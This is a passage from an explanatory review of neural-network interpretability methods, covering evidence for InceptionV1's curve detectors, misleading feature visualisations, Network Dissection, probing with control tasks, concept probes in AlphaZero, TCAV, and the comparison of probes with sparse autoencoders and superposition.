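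The experiment provides little evidence about curves in particular, though. Each block of InceptionV1 has parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and the experiment sampled units from the 3×3 and pooling branches. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) notes that the curve detectors in mixed3b are concentrated in the 5×5 branch.

### Visualisations that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that includes a classifier for telling photographs from synthesised images. The circuit passes on the activation of a feather unit if the input is a photograph, and of a doughnut unit if it is synthesised. A researcher who visualises the combined unit therefore sees a doughnut, although in photographs the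 unit responds only to feathers. When they scrambled the visualisations of the whole last layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

The second result matters more here because it comes from an unmodified network, and no one suspects that anybody tampered with the curve detectors. The experiment used visualisations of the last-layer units of InceptionV1, each of which corresponds to a known class. If a synthesised cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. But in the first two thirds of the layers, its activations resembled those for cat photographs only about as much as activations for photographs of unrelated things did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

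Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the problem is partly inherent to visualisation. A visualisation shows the input that activates a unit most, which reveals very little about how the unit responds to other inputs. In the edge example, a second unit could reach its maximum of 3 on the same patch and still output 2.9 for a horizontal edge. Its visualisation would be the same, but "vertical edge" would be a poor name for it. They showed that this difficulty remains even under fairly strong assumptions about the unit, such as that its activation only rises as pixels get brighter.

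They tested class units, which are many layers away from the pixels. A unit in mixed3b has far fewer layers where something could go wrong, but the proof applies to curve detectors too. Their advice is to use visualisations to explore, not to confirm, and always to combine them with other methods. For the curve detectors, the synthesised images are a good way to arrive at the label "curve", which the other six arguments then have to test.

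### Photographs across the range of activations

The second argument uses photographs from ImageNet. The photographs that activate a unit most strongly reliably contain curves at the expected angle, while those that activate it moderately tend to contain flatter curves or curves at a slightly different angle. This rules out the possibility that the synthesised image is an extreme case and that the unit does something else at ordinary levels of activation.

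Cammarata checked this for unit 379 by sorting more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into four groups: curves at the unit's preferred angle, curves more than 45 degrees from that angle, imperfect curves, and images without a curve. The activations clearly separated the groups, and the strongest came almost entirely from curves.

The unit is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. Many of the images that activated it weakly had no curve that he could see. The researchers weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs, so that an activation of 500 in one image out of 1,000 counts as much as an activation of 5 in one image out of 10. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output.

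That leaves 45%, which is a large share for a unit described as a curve detector. The researchers suspected labelling errors and noisy images. When they traced the weak activations to the earlier units that caused them, they found that many of the images contained faint curves Cammarata had missed, and they suggested that the unit detects such curves better than people do. They may well be right, but this explanation treats the network as correct and the human label as wrong in exactly the cases where the two disagree. It would be more convincing if other people had found the faint curves without the network's help.

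Photographs can also correct a label that visualisation suggests. One unit in the next layer, mixed4a, looks like a detector for upward-facing curves when visualised, but the photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans from an angle, so "tilted circle" is a better description. In the part of the network between detectors for abstract shapes and detectors for everyday objects, choosing a label is a matter of judgement.

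### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

A curve in a photograph belongs to an object, such as a wheel, clock or plate, and has a colour, texture and background, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the curve itself. The researchers therefore drew their own curves and varied the angle and radius separately. These simple drawings raised the units' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for ImageNet images. The units responded only to curves near their preferred angle, but did so across a wide range of radii, and colour made little difference. Since the drawings contain no clocks, wheels or other objects, such objects can't explain the responses.

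To test whether the units respond to any shape with the right orientation, the researchers drew angles, each formed by two straight lines meeting at a corner. A unit responded somewhat when either line matched the orientation of its preferred curve, and more when both did. The response kept growing as the researchers gradually rounded off the corner. Straight lines and sharp corners never produced a strong activation.

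In the same drawings, changes in angle or radius that a person could barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. A person's judgement that something is a curve is more stable than this, so the unit matches the concept less closely than its name suggests. The units are also somewhat more active when short lines cross the curve at right angles, like the minute marks on a clock face. The researchers had several explanations for this but did not clearly favour one.

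The fourth argument comes from rotating photographs that excited one unit. As a photograph turned, that unit's activation fell and the activation of the unit for the next angle rose. This shows that the ten units detect the same thing at different angles. If they were unrelated detectors, such as one for the rims of cups and another for eyebrows, there would be no reason to expect this pattern.

Olah and colleagues write that the units together cover the full 360 degrees, but unevenly. Other units, which respond to curves at two different angles, partly fill the two large gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that looks for directions instead of single units, to find more curve detectors in the gaps.

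### Reading the incoming weights

The four arguments so far are based only on how the unit responds to inputs, and even a very large set of test images can't rule out that it also responds to a second kind of input that nobody tested. The fifth argument is based on the weights that produce the activation.

The curve detectors get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a curve detector in mixed3b, with one weight for each position where the early unit could be active. When the two units are tuned to the same angle, the positive weights in the grid form the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later unit in effect adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along the path the whole curve would take. When they are tuned to opposite angles, the weights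 along that path are negative.

Suppose the five positions along the curve each have a weight of 1 and the 20 surrounding positions each have a weight of −0.2. A single curve that activates the early unit by 1 at only those five positions gives a total of 5. A texture full of little curves, which activates the early unit by 1 at all 25 positions, gives 5 − 4 = 1. The negative weights keep the unit from responding to texture as if it were shape, an error some sceptics suspected these networks of making in general.

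The grids also rotate along with the preferred angle, so a researcher who understands one curve detector largely understands the other nine.

The weights contain no obvious second cause of activation, which is better evidence against one than any set of test images. The evidence is still incomplete, because the researchers do not understand the role of many smaller weights, and the effects of small weights can add up. Each grid is also a simplification that combines two steps of the network's calculation into one and ignores a nonlinearity between them.

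### What later layers do with curves

The sixth argument is that later units use the curve detectors as one would expect. This matters because a unit could detect curves perfectly and still be irrelevant to the rest of the network, like the stripe unit in the earlier zebra example. Units in the next layer that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces take input from the curve detectors. A circle detector, for example, combines curve detectors for different angles, each in the position where a circle would have a curve at that angle.

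This partly satisfies Freiesleben's functional role condition, because the curve units feed into circle units, which would be strange if the curve units detected something else. It does not show how much these units affect the final classification.

### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

Explanations of weights are easy to invent after the fact, because a researcher who expects to find a curve detector can pick out the weights that fit and ignore the rest. The seventh argument, rebuilding the circuit by hand, is the best protection against this. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a new network from their understanding of the algorithm, in which edge filters combine into lines, lines into early curves, and lines and early curves into full curves. They used a short Python program to set about 50,000 weights across five layers, without training the network or copying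 weights from InceptionV1.

They then compared the handmade units with the natural ones on drawn curves and found that the responses were approximately the same across a range of angles and radii. This suggests that their account didn't leave out anything essential.

Few claims about neural networks have to face such a demanding test. It shows that the algorithm the researchers describe is enough to detect curves, but not that InceptionV1 does nothing more. InceptionV1 does do more, since the handmade version copes less well with varied colours and textures. Some of the small weights that the researchers could not explain may be responsible for the difference, though nobody has shown this.

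Olah and colleagues conclude from the seven arguments that curves cause these units to activate, that each unit responds to a different angle, and that anything else activates them only rarely or weakly, if at all. They accept that a rare second kind of input could also activate them. Units that respond to several kinds of input are common elsewhere in InceptionV1, and one responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. The evidence that the ten units are curve detectors is about as strong as such evidence gets, even with the weak activations and the sensitivity to tiny changes, but it took several researchers months to produce.

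### Do other networks learn the same detectors?

If every network learned the same features, those months would be well spent, because the results would apply to other networks. Olah and colleagues use the term *universality* for the claim that similar features and circuits form across different networks and tasks. They imagine that researchers could draw up a periodic table of visual features if the claim is true. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to study each important network separately and hope it isn't replaced within a year.

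The evidence in 2020 for universality, the idea that different networks learn similar features, was that curve detectors also appear in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, three image classifiers with different designs. All three also contain units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, a pattern that often occurs at the boundary of an object when the background is out of focus. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports fifteen such units in one layer of InceptionV1. These units are more interesting for universality than curve detectors because nobody expected them, whereas researchers who look for curves in a new network know what they hope to see. However, curve detectors have the advantage that biologists had already found them in the visual cortex of animals.

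Olah and colleagues describe their own evidence for universality as anecdotal. Earlier researchers had shown that different networks develop units whose activations are highly correlated, but correlated units can detect different things. A unit for fur and a unit for dogs' bodies, for example, would be highly correlated on most photographs. To establish universality, researchers would have to run the full set of tests on the same feature in many networks, and then show that the weights that build it also have the same structure. Curve detectors are also an easy case. Almost any system that recognises objects by their outlines has a use for curves, so their recurrence is weak evidence about features in later layers.

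More recent studies of curve detectors have mostly returned to InceptionV1, so they add little direct evidence about whether the detectors recur in other networks. They do bear on what might recur. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that InceptionV1's curve detectors all read from a single continuous structure, which they call a curve manifold. Their method matches a concept to a small block of directions rather than a single direction, and activations can vary smoothly within the block.

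The simplest version of the idea needs only two numbers. Suppose the layer represents a curve at angle *θ* by the pair (cos *θ*, sin *θ*), so that all possible angles together form a circle. A unit that prefers the angle *φ* could then compute

*a* = *g*(cos *φ* cos *θ* + sin *φ* sin *θ* − 0.5) = *g*(cos(*θ* − *φ*) − 0.5)

With ten units spaced 36 degrees apart, a curve at one unit's preferred angle activates that unit at 0.5 and each of its neighbours at about 0.31. A curve halfway between two units activates each of them at about 0.45. No unit prefers the halfway angle, but the layer represents it as precisely as the other angles. The structure Fel and colleagues found is more complicated than a circle, but its units relate to the whole structure in a similar way.

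On this account, the ten curve detectors are samples of one continuous manifold, and the number ten has no special significance. Another network might represent the angles of curves in the same way but sample them with six units, or with sixteen at different preferred angles. A researcher who compared the two networks unit by unit would find few exact matches. Fel and colleagues also applied their method to two other image models, but the structures they report there represent other concepts. In DINOv3, a vision network trained without labels, they found manifolds for lighting and shadows. The question that the 2020 comparison left open can now be stated more precisely: do those models also contain the curve manifold?

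## Checking a network against a list of human concepts

Several researchers spent months checking ten curve detectors, and an image classifier can have thousands of units. A quicker approach is to start with concepts that people have already labelled and have a program look for matches. The program can compare each unit with the labels, as in Network Dissection, or use a probe to search a whole layer for a concept. TCAV, the method that linked aprons to gender, also estimates how a concept affects the network's output. The results of all these methods depend on which examples people labelled.

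### Scoring a unit by overlap

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated each unit of an image network as a detector that marks where a concept appears in an image. They merged five image collections into a dataset called Broden, which labels the exact pixels that belong to a lamp, a wheel or a patch of grass, but labels textures and scenes for whole images. In a conference talk on the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues gave its size as 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

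For each unit, the program runs every image through the network and finds the threshold *T* that only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed:

P(*a* > *T*) = 0.005

It then enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and marks the pixels where the activation reaches *T*. For each concept, it calculates the *intersection over union*, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels that are both marked and in the concept) ÷ (pixels that are marked, in the concept, or both)

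The program adds up both counts over the whole dataset before dividing, leaving out images that have no labels of the relevant type. Suppose a unit marks 200 pixels, the concept covers 300, and 60 pixels are in both. The union is 200 + 300 − 60 = 440 pixels, so the score is 60/440, or about 0.14. A perfect match would score 1. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its highest score for any concept was above 0.04, and labelled it with that concept.

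IoU is a strict measure because it penalises a unit for marking either too much or too little. In the example, 30% of the marked pixels belong to the concept (the *precision*) and the unit finds 20% of the concept's pixels (the *recall*). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.24. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists about a dozen measures that researchers have used to judge labels for units, so a reader can't compare the numbers in two papers without checking which measure each one used.

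Zhou and colleagues applied the method to the last convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, such as kitchens and coasts. They counted 81 object detectors among the layer's 256 units. These detected only 40 different objects, since some objects had several detectors. Two units matched mountains, for example, with scores of 0.13 and 0.11. Another matched cars with a score of 0.13, although the training labels named only places.

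The task a network is trained on affects which concepts its units represent. Bau and colleagues found almost no colour detectors in a network that was trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs and had never received a coloured input. They suggest that units come to represent the concepts a network needs for its task.

### Is a score of 0.04 enough?

The 0.04 cut-off is very low. The unit in the example would still pass if only 20 of its 200 marked pixels fell inside the concept and the other 180 fell outside it, since 20/480 is just above 0.04.

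Freiesleben objects that the authors never explain this number, and that even their best examples reach only about 0.30. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off for any concept. Only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit, while up to 37 units match "airplane". He concludes that the evidence for concepts in single units is weak.

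Bau and colleagues argue that the exact cut-off matters little for their main purpose, comparing networks, because changing it alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. They also expected networks to spread some concepts over several units, so the 37 airplane units don't contradict their claims. To avoid rewarding such duplicates, they ranked networks by the number of different concepts detected. This is a good defence of the comparison between networks, but it doesn't explain why a particular unit with a score of 0.05 should be called an airplane detector.

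The scores are low partly because every unit marks about 0.5% of the pixels, however large the concept is. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, a unit that marks nothing else can score at most 0.5/5 = 0.10. A unit that marked 0.5% of the pixels at random would score at most 0.005 on average for any one concept, so the cut-off is at least eight times the average chance score. However, the program keeps the best of 1,197 scores, which makes a high score by chance more likely. A unit that passes is probably related to its label, but the label may describe only a small part of what the unit responds to.

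People judged the labels more favourably. Bau and colleagues selected units that people had found interpretable in a version of AlexNet trained on places. They showed raters 15 image patches that strongly activated each unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, these figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the low first-layer figure to Broden, which has too few words for simple colours and textures. But the patches all came from the top of each unit's activation range, so a label that fits them well may not fit patches that activate the unit less strongly.

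Some of the disagreements show how the vocabulary affects the result. The program labeled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", and another "sky" where the person chose "blue". Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that isn't in Broden.

### Rotating the axes

Earlier researchers had reported that random combinations of units were as easy to interpret as single units. If that were true, a unit that matched "car" would not be special, because almost any combination of units in the layer would match some concept.

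Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the layer's axes. Imagine a layer with two units, one that outputs 1 for dogs and one that outputs 1 for cars. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces their activations *a*₁ and *a*₂ with

*r*₁ = 0.71*a*₁ + 0.71*a*₂

*r*₂ = −0.71*a*₁ + 0.71*a*₂

After the rotation, a dog gives activations of (0.71, −0.71) and a car gives (0.71, 0.71). The first new unit responds equally to dogs and cars, so neither label fits it. The next layer can reverse the rotation and recover the original activations exactly, so no information is lost.

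Zhou, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and the number of different concepts detected fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. In an extended version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), they repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number of detectors fell in both. When they retrained the layers above the rotated one, accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without a rotation.

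The rotation result is the most convincing in the work, because it doesn't depend much on whether 0.04 is a sensible cut-off. The same cut-off applied before and after the rotation, and far fewer units passed afterwards. Training had aligned concepts with single units to some extent, even though the network could do its job just as well without this alignment. Training methods can disrupt the alignment. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, made AlexNet's units much less interpretable but left its accuracy about the same (50.5% instead of 50.0%).

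The test compared single units with random directions, though. A researcher with labelled examples can instead look for the direction that best fits a concept.

### Probes

A probe does this with a small classifier. In its simplest form, it is a logistic classifier, which multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total to a probability:

*p* = *σ*(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*), where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

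Suppose the activations are 2, 0 and 1, the weights are 1.5, −1 and 0.5, and the offset *b* is −2. The total is 3 + 0 + 0.5 − 2 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82 that the concept is present. The researcher trains the weights on labelled examples while keeping the network fixed, then measures the probe's accuracy on examples it hasn't seen.

High accuracy shows that information about the concept is present in the layer, but not that the network uses it. In the earlier zebra network, for example, a probe for stripes would be right every time, although the network hardly uses stripes.

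A layer can't contain any information about a photograph that wasn't already in the pixels, so in this sense every concept is present in the input. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that an encrypted image holds the same information as the original but is much harder to understand. A network's layers can make information easier to extract. A linear probe therefore tests whether a weighted sum of the layer's activations is enough to extract the concept. A more powerful probe may succeed only because it does computation that the network has not done.

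### Did the probe do the work?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), the authors devised a way to check for this. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, using probes that predict each word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. For comparison, they made up a *control task* by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Dog" might get the tag for a preposition, and it would keep that tag wherever it occurred. There is no pattern to discover, so a probe can do well only by memorising the tag for each word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

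selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are almost equally good at parts of speech. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can also learn random tags almost perfectly, so its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is little evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer worked better. Simple probes can memorise too, since even the linear probe got 71.2% on random tags.

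Selectivity can change the conclusion about where a network represents something. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but a linear probe's selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may look better only because it makes individual words easier to identify, which helps a probe memorise.

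That explanation also exposes a weakness in control tasks. The random tag depends only on which word it is, so a layer that identifies words clearly makes the control task easier, and a high score doesn't come from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a method that extracts the answer by prompting. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that random labels can't be encoded in the representation.

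Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them to test for a particular shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a language model's hidden state into another run, called patching, would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so position alone can't explain the results.

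In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat low selectivity as inconclusive. The layer may still encode the concept, but the probe's accuracy isn't good evidence that it does.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Image classifiers and language models learn from data that people produced, which may explain why human concepts are found inside them. AlphaZero is a harder test because it learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network, combined with a search through possible moves, plays better than any person. McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, probed the network to find out whether it had still acquired concepts that human chess players use.

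The researchers defined a concept as any function that turns a chess position into a number. For example, "has a bishop pair" is 1 if the player has a bishop on each colour of square and 0 otherwise. Other concepts, such as the mobility of the pieces or the safety of the king, take a range of values. Many came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with a handwritten formula for evaluating positions, and the researchers programmed another 116 themselves. They didn't have to label positions by hand, because a program could calculate every concept for every position.

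The network has 20 blocks of layers, each of which outputs 256 activations for every square of the board, or 16,384 in total. The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and trained a separate probe for each concept, at each block and at many points during AlphaZero's training. They used logistic probes for yes-or-no concepts and linear ones for the rest, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. For a concept with a range of values, they scored the probe by

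*r*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the mean)

A score of 1 means the probe is always exactly right, and 0 means it does no better than guessing the average every time.

There were two controls. Probes trained directly on the input showed how much the network had added, since some concepts, such as the number of pieces, are easy to read from the board. Probes trained to predict random numbers showed whether a probe could fit arbitrary values.

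Many concepts were easier to extract from inside the network than from its input. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, *r*² was very low early in training, but it was above 0.75 from the tenth block onward once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps. Many concepts began to get easier to extract at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves also changed rapidly. A second training run gave similar results.

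The probes also showed where in the network each concept was easiest to extract. Accuracy for "the opponent threatens checkmate" kept rising through the network, which suggests that the network calculates at least one move ahead. But for threats in general and for the balance of material, accuracy peaked in an early block and then fell sharply. The network may use this information and then discard it, or convert it to a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Probing only the last layer would have missed it.

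### What the chess probes could not settle

Some concepts, many of them about pawns, had low scores everywhere, but this doesn't prove that they are absent from the network. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a channel that is active on the square of a queen that can be captured. The channel contains all the information, but a probe with a penalty on its weights will use only a few of them. It will cover only the squares where queens are most often captured, so its score will be below 1. The penalty probably lowers the scores of pawn concepts most, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

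A mediocre score can also mean that the network and the concept's author evaluate things differently. The researchers looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and White could take Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish extends its search during an exchange of pieces, so its formula doesn't have to allow for the capture. AlphaZero's network does have to allow for it, because AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange. This difference between the programs explains the errors, and the researchers found it in the first combination of concept, block and training step they examined.

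A probe may score highly by detecting something that accompanies the concept in human games rather than the concept itself. Testing on new positions won't reveal this if the two also occur together there. McGrath and colleagues accept that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" also used the values of human chess concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. Material was the best predictor early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only later. A player could plausibly develop this way, but a concept can predict the estimate without influencing it.

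The study is good evidence that human chess concepts are easy to extract from a network that never saw a human game. It can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge those concepts cover, because every probe started from a concept people already had. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later worked in the other direction, taking concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters.

### From a classifier to a concept vector

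TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) starts with the same kind of classifier but adds a step that involves the network's output. A user who wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's zebra predictions collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. She records one layer's activations for both sets and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface, and the *concept activation vector* is the direction at right angles to it, pointing towards the activations for the striped pictures.

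In a layer with two units, suppose the classifier's weights are 3 and 4. They form a vector of length √(9 + 16) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives a concept vector of length 1:

**v** = (0.6, 0.8)

The next step is to see what happens to the zebra score *h* when the activations for a zebra photograph move slightly in this direction. For a photograph **x**, Kim and colleagues define the sensitivity as

*S*(**x**) = 0.6 × ∂*h*/∂*a*₁ + 0.8 × ∂*h*/∂*a*₂

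where the derivatives are the rates at which the zebra score changes with each activation. They differ between photographs, because the layers above are not linear. With four photographs, the results might be:

| Zebra photograph | ∂*h*/∂*a*₁ | ∂*h*/∂*a*₂ | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The TCAV score is the share of photographs with a positive sensitivity. Here it is 0.75, because adding a little more "stripe" raises the zebra score for three of the four photographs.

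Any two sets of pictures will produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), this test removed a spurious link between zebras and dots.

### What a TCAV score measures

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, not its size. Photographs 1 and 2 count equally, although the sensitivity is ten times as large for the first. In the invented zebra network, the output is 2 × (mane unit) + 0.01 × (stripe unit). If the concept vector for stripes points along the stripe unit, the sensitivity is 0.01 for every zebra. Stripes therefore get the highest possible TCAV score of 1, the same as manes, which have 200 times the effect. Kim and colleagues note that a user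 could choose a measure that takes size into account.

Low scores are also ambiguous. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) gives the usual reading, in which a score near 1 means the concept pushes predictions towards the class, a low score means it pushes them away, and 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. But *α-TCAV* (2026) points out that TCAV counts a sensitivity of exactly zero the same as a negative sensitivity. If the zebra network had a third unit with no effect on the output, that unit's TCAV score would be 0, which a user would read as strong evidence against zebras.

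Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in a case where they could estimate the right answer. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with captions, and varied how often the caption was wrong. To see what each network relied on, they removed the captions and measured how much its accuracy fell. The networks recognised cabs mostly from the picture, but varied in how much they relied on the picture or the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely followed this pattern. When 50 people looked at saliency maps for the same networks, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

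That is encouraging, though a picture and its caption are much easier to tell apart than most pairs of concepts. The method also helped a doctor examine a network that grades diabetic eye disease. Certain aneurysms had a fairly high score for the mildest grade, although doctors associate them with a more severe one. The network's sensitivity to these aneurysms might explain why it often rated mild cases as moderate. The doctor wanted to tell it to give the aneurysms less weight.

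### Orange instead of basketball

None of these checks can correct a badly chosen set of examples. In Freiesleben's basketball problem, a layer has one unit for orange and one for round shapes. A user collects pictures of basketballs, each of which produces the activations (3, 1). Her comparison pictures show plates and wheels, which are round but not orange, so they produce (0, 1). The second unit has the same activation in both sets, so the classifier gives it no weight. The resulting concept vector, (1, 0), is the direction for orange, although the user has labelled it "basketball".

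The classifier will be perfectly accurate, even on new pictures from the same source, because basketballs are the only orange things in those too. The significance test will not reveal the mistake either, since the colour orange can have a consistent effect on the output. If she then applies the vector to a class such as traffic cones, she may wrongly conclude that the network recognises them by their resemblance to basketballs.

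She can fix this by choosing better comparison pictures. If she adds some traffic cones, which give (3, 0), colour alone no longer separates the sets. The classifier that leaves the widest gap between them now has the direction (0.32, 0.95), which depends mainly on shape. But this direction doesn't quite represent "basketball" either, because a pumpkin would also give (3, 1), and no classifier could tell it from a basketball using these two units. The layer doesn't distinguish them, and she will find this out only if she thinks to try a pumpkin.

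Kim and colleagues built a vector for "CEO" and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, perhaps because the CEOs in the examples wore suits. To make a concept more precise, they suggest training the classifier to distinguish it from related concepts instead of random pictures, for instance stripes from dots and mesh. This removes from the vector what patterned surfaces have in common, but the user still has to know which alternatives to include.

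This is less of a problem for chess probes, because a program can determine exactly whether a player has the bishop pair in any position. Nobody has such a rule for basketballs, so researchers have to define the concept by examples.

### How the methods fare now

The original studies tested networks that are now old, such as AlexNet and ELMo, so the networks' scores are mainly of historical interest. The important question now is whether the methods still work on newer models and compare well with newer tools.

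Probes have done well against their main alternative, the sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, without concept labels. *AxBench* (2025) compared methods for detecting labelled concepts in text from the activations of language models. The best were probes, a supervised method called ReFT-r1, and the difference in means, which subtracts the average activations for text without the concept from the average for text with it. There was no significant difference between these three. Five supervised methods, all of which take much less compute to train, significantly outperformed standard sparse autoencoders. The success of the difference in means is also encouraging for concept vectors because, like TCAV, this method finds a direction from one set of examples with the concept and one without.

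*SynthSAEBench* (2026) reached a similar result with artificial activations, where the researchers knew exactly which features were present. Logistic probes had an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. The paper cites *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which found the same pattern in real language models. However, *SynthSAEBench* tested only the 4,096 most common features, and a probe for a rare concept would have fewer examples to learn from.

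Comparing linear probes with sparse autoencoder latents isn't entirely fair, because the probes are trained on the labels later used for the test. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) shows the difference in a physics model with 256 activations. A linear probe could predict errors in the model's estimate of a particle's direction, with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent of the sparse autoencoder passed the paper's tests for this concept. The probe could combine all 256 activations, whereas a sparse autoencoder is meant to isolate pieces of information that a researcher can examine one at a time.

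Recent work on TCAV has focused on making its scores more stable. *α-TCAV* traces their randomness to two sources, the choice of test inputs and the choice of examples used to train the concept vector. A user can measure the second by splitting the examples into groups and training a vector on each. With 300 examples, ten groups of 30 would give ten scores, and the user could see how much they disagree. But if the concept were "basketball" and all 300 examples showed orange balls, the ten scores could agree perfectly and still measure the wrong concept, such as the color orange.

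## Separating concepts that share neurons

Probes and concept vectors can only find concepts that researchers thought to look for. If every unit stood for one thing, they could list everything a layer represents by going through it unit by unit. The ten curve detectors come close to standing for one thing each, but many units do not. The InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs is *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that units with one clear meaning seem rare in large language models.

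Concepts may share neurons because of *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by letting the features' directions overlap. If this explanation is right, the concepts are still in the layer, and researchers need to find their directions. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), though they still disagree about how well its latents match human concepts.

### Units that don't line up with features

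A layer's units can be polysemantic even when it has enough units for all its features. The rotated layer described earlier had two units for two features, dogs and cars, but neither feature's direction lined up with a unit. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. In the other two, the network stores features in some form other than directions, or its representations don't break down into features at all.

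Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect some alignment between features and units. In many layers, the nonlinear function *g* acts on each unit separately, which distinguishes the units from other directions in the layer and gives the layer what they call a *privileged basis*. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words, don't have one. A programmer could rotate all the embeddings and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing the model's output, so there is no reason for any single number in an embedding to have a meaning. Even with a privileged basis, features can't each have their own unit if there are more features than units.

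### Three features in two dimensions

To study this, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features **x** into a shorter list **h** and then recover the original:

**h** = *W***x**

**x**′ = *g*(*W*ᵀ**h** + **b**)

Each column of the weight table *W* is the direction that stores one feature. *W*ᵀ, the same table with rows and columns exchanged, reads each feature back by measuring how far **h** points along that feature's direction. As before, *g* replaces negative numbers with zero.

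The smallest interesting case has three features and two units, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

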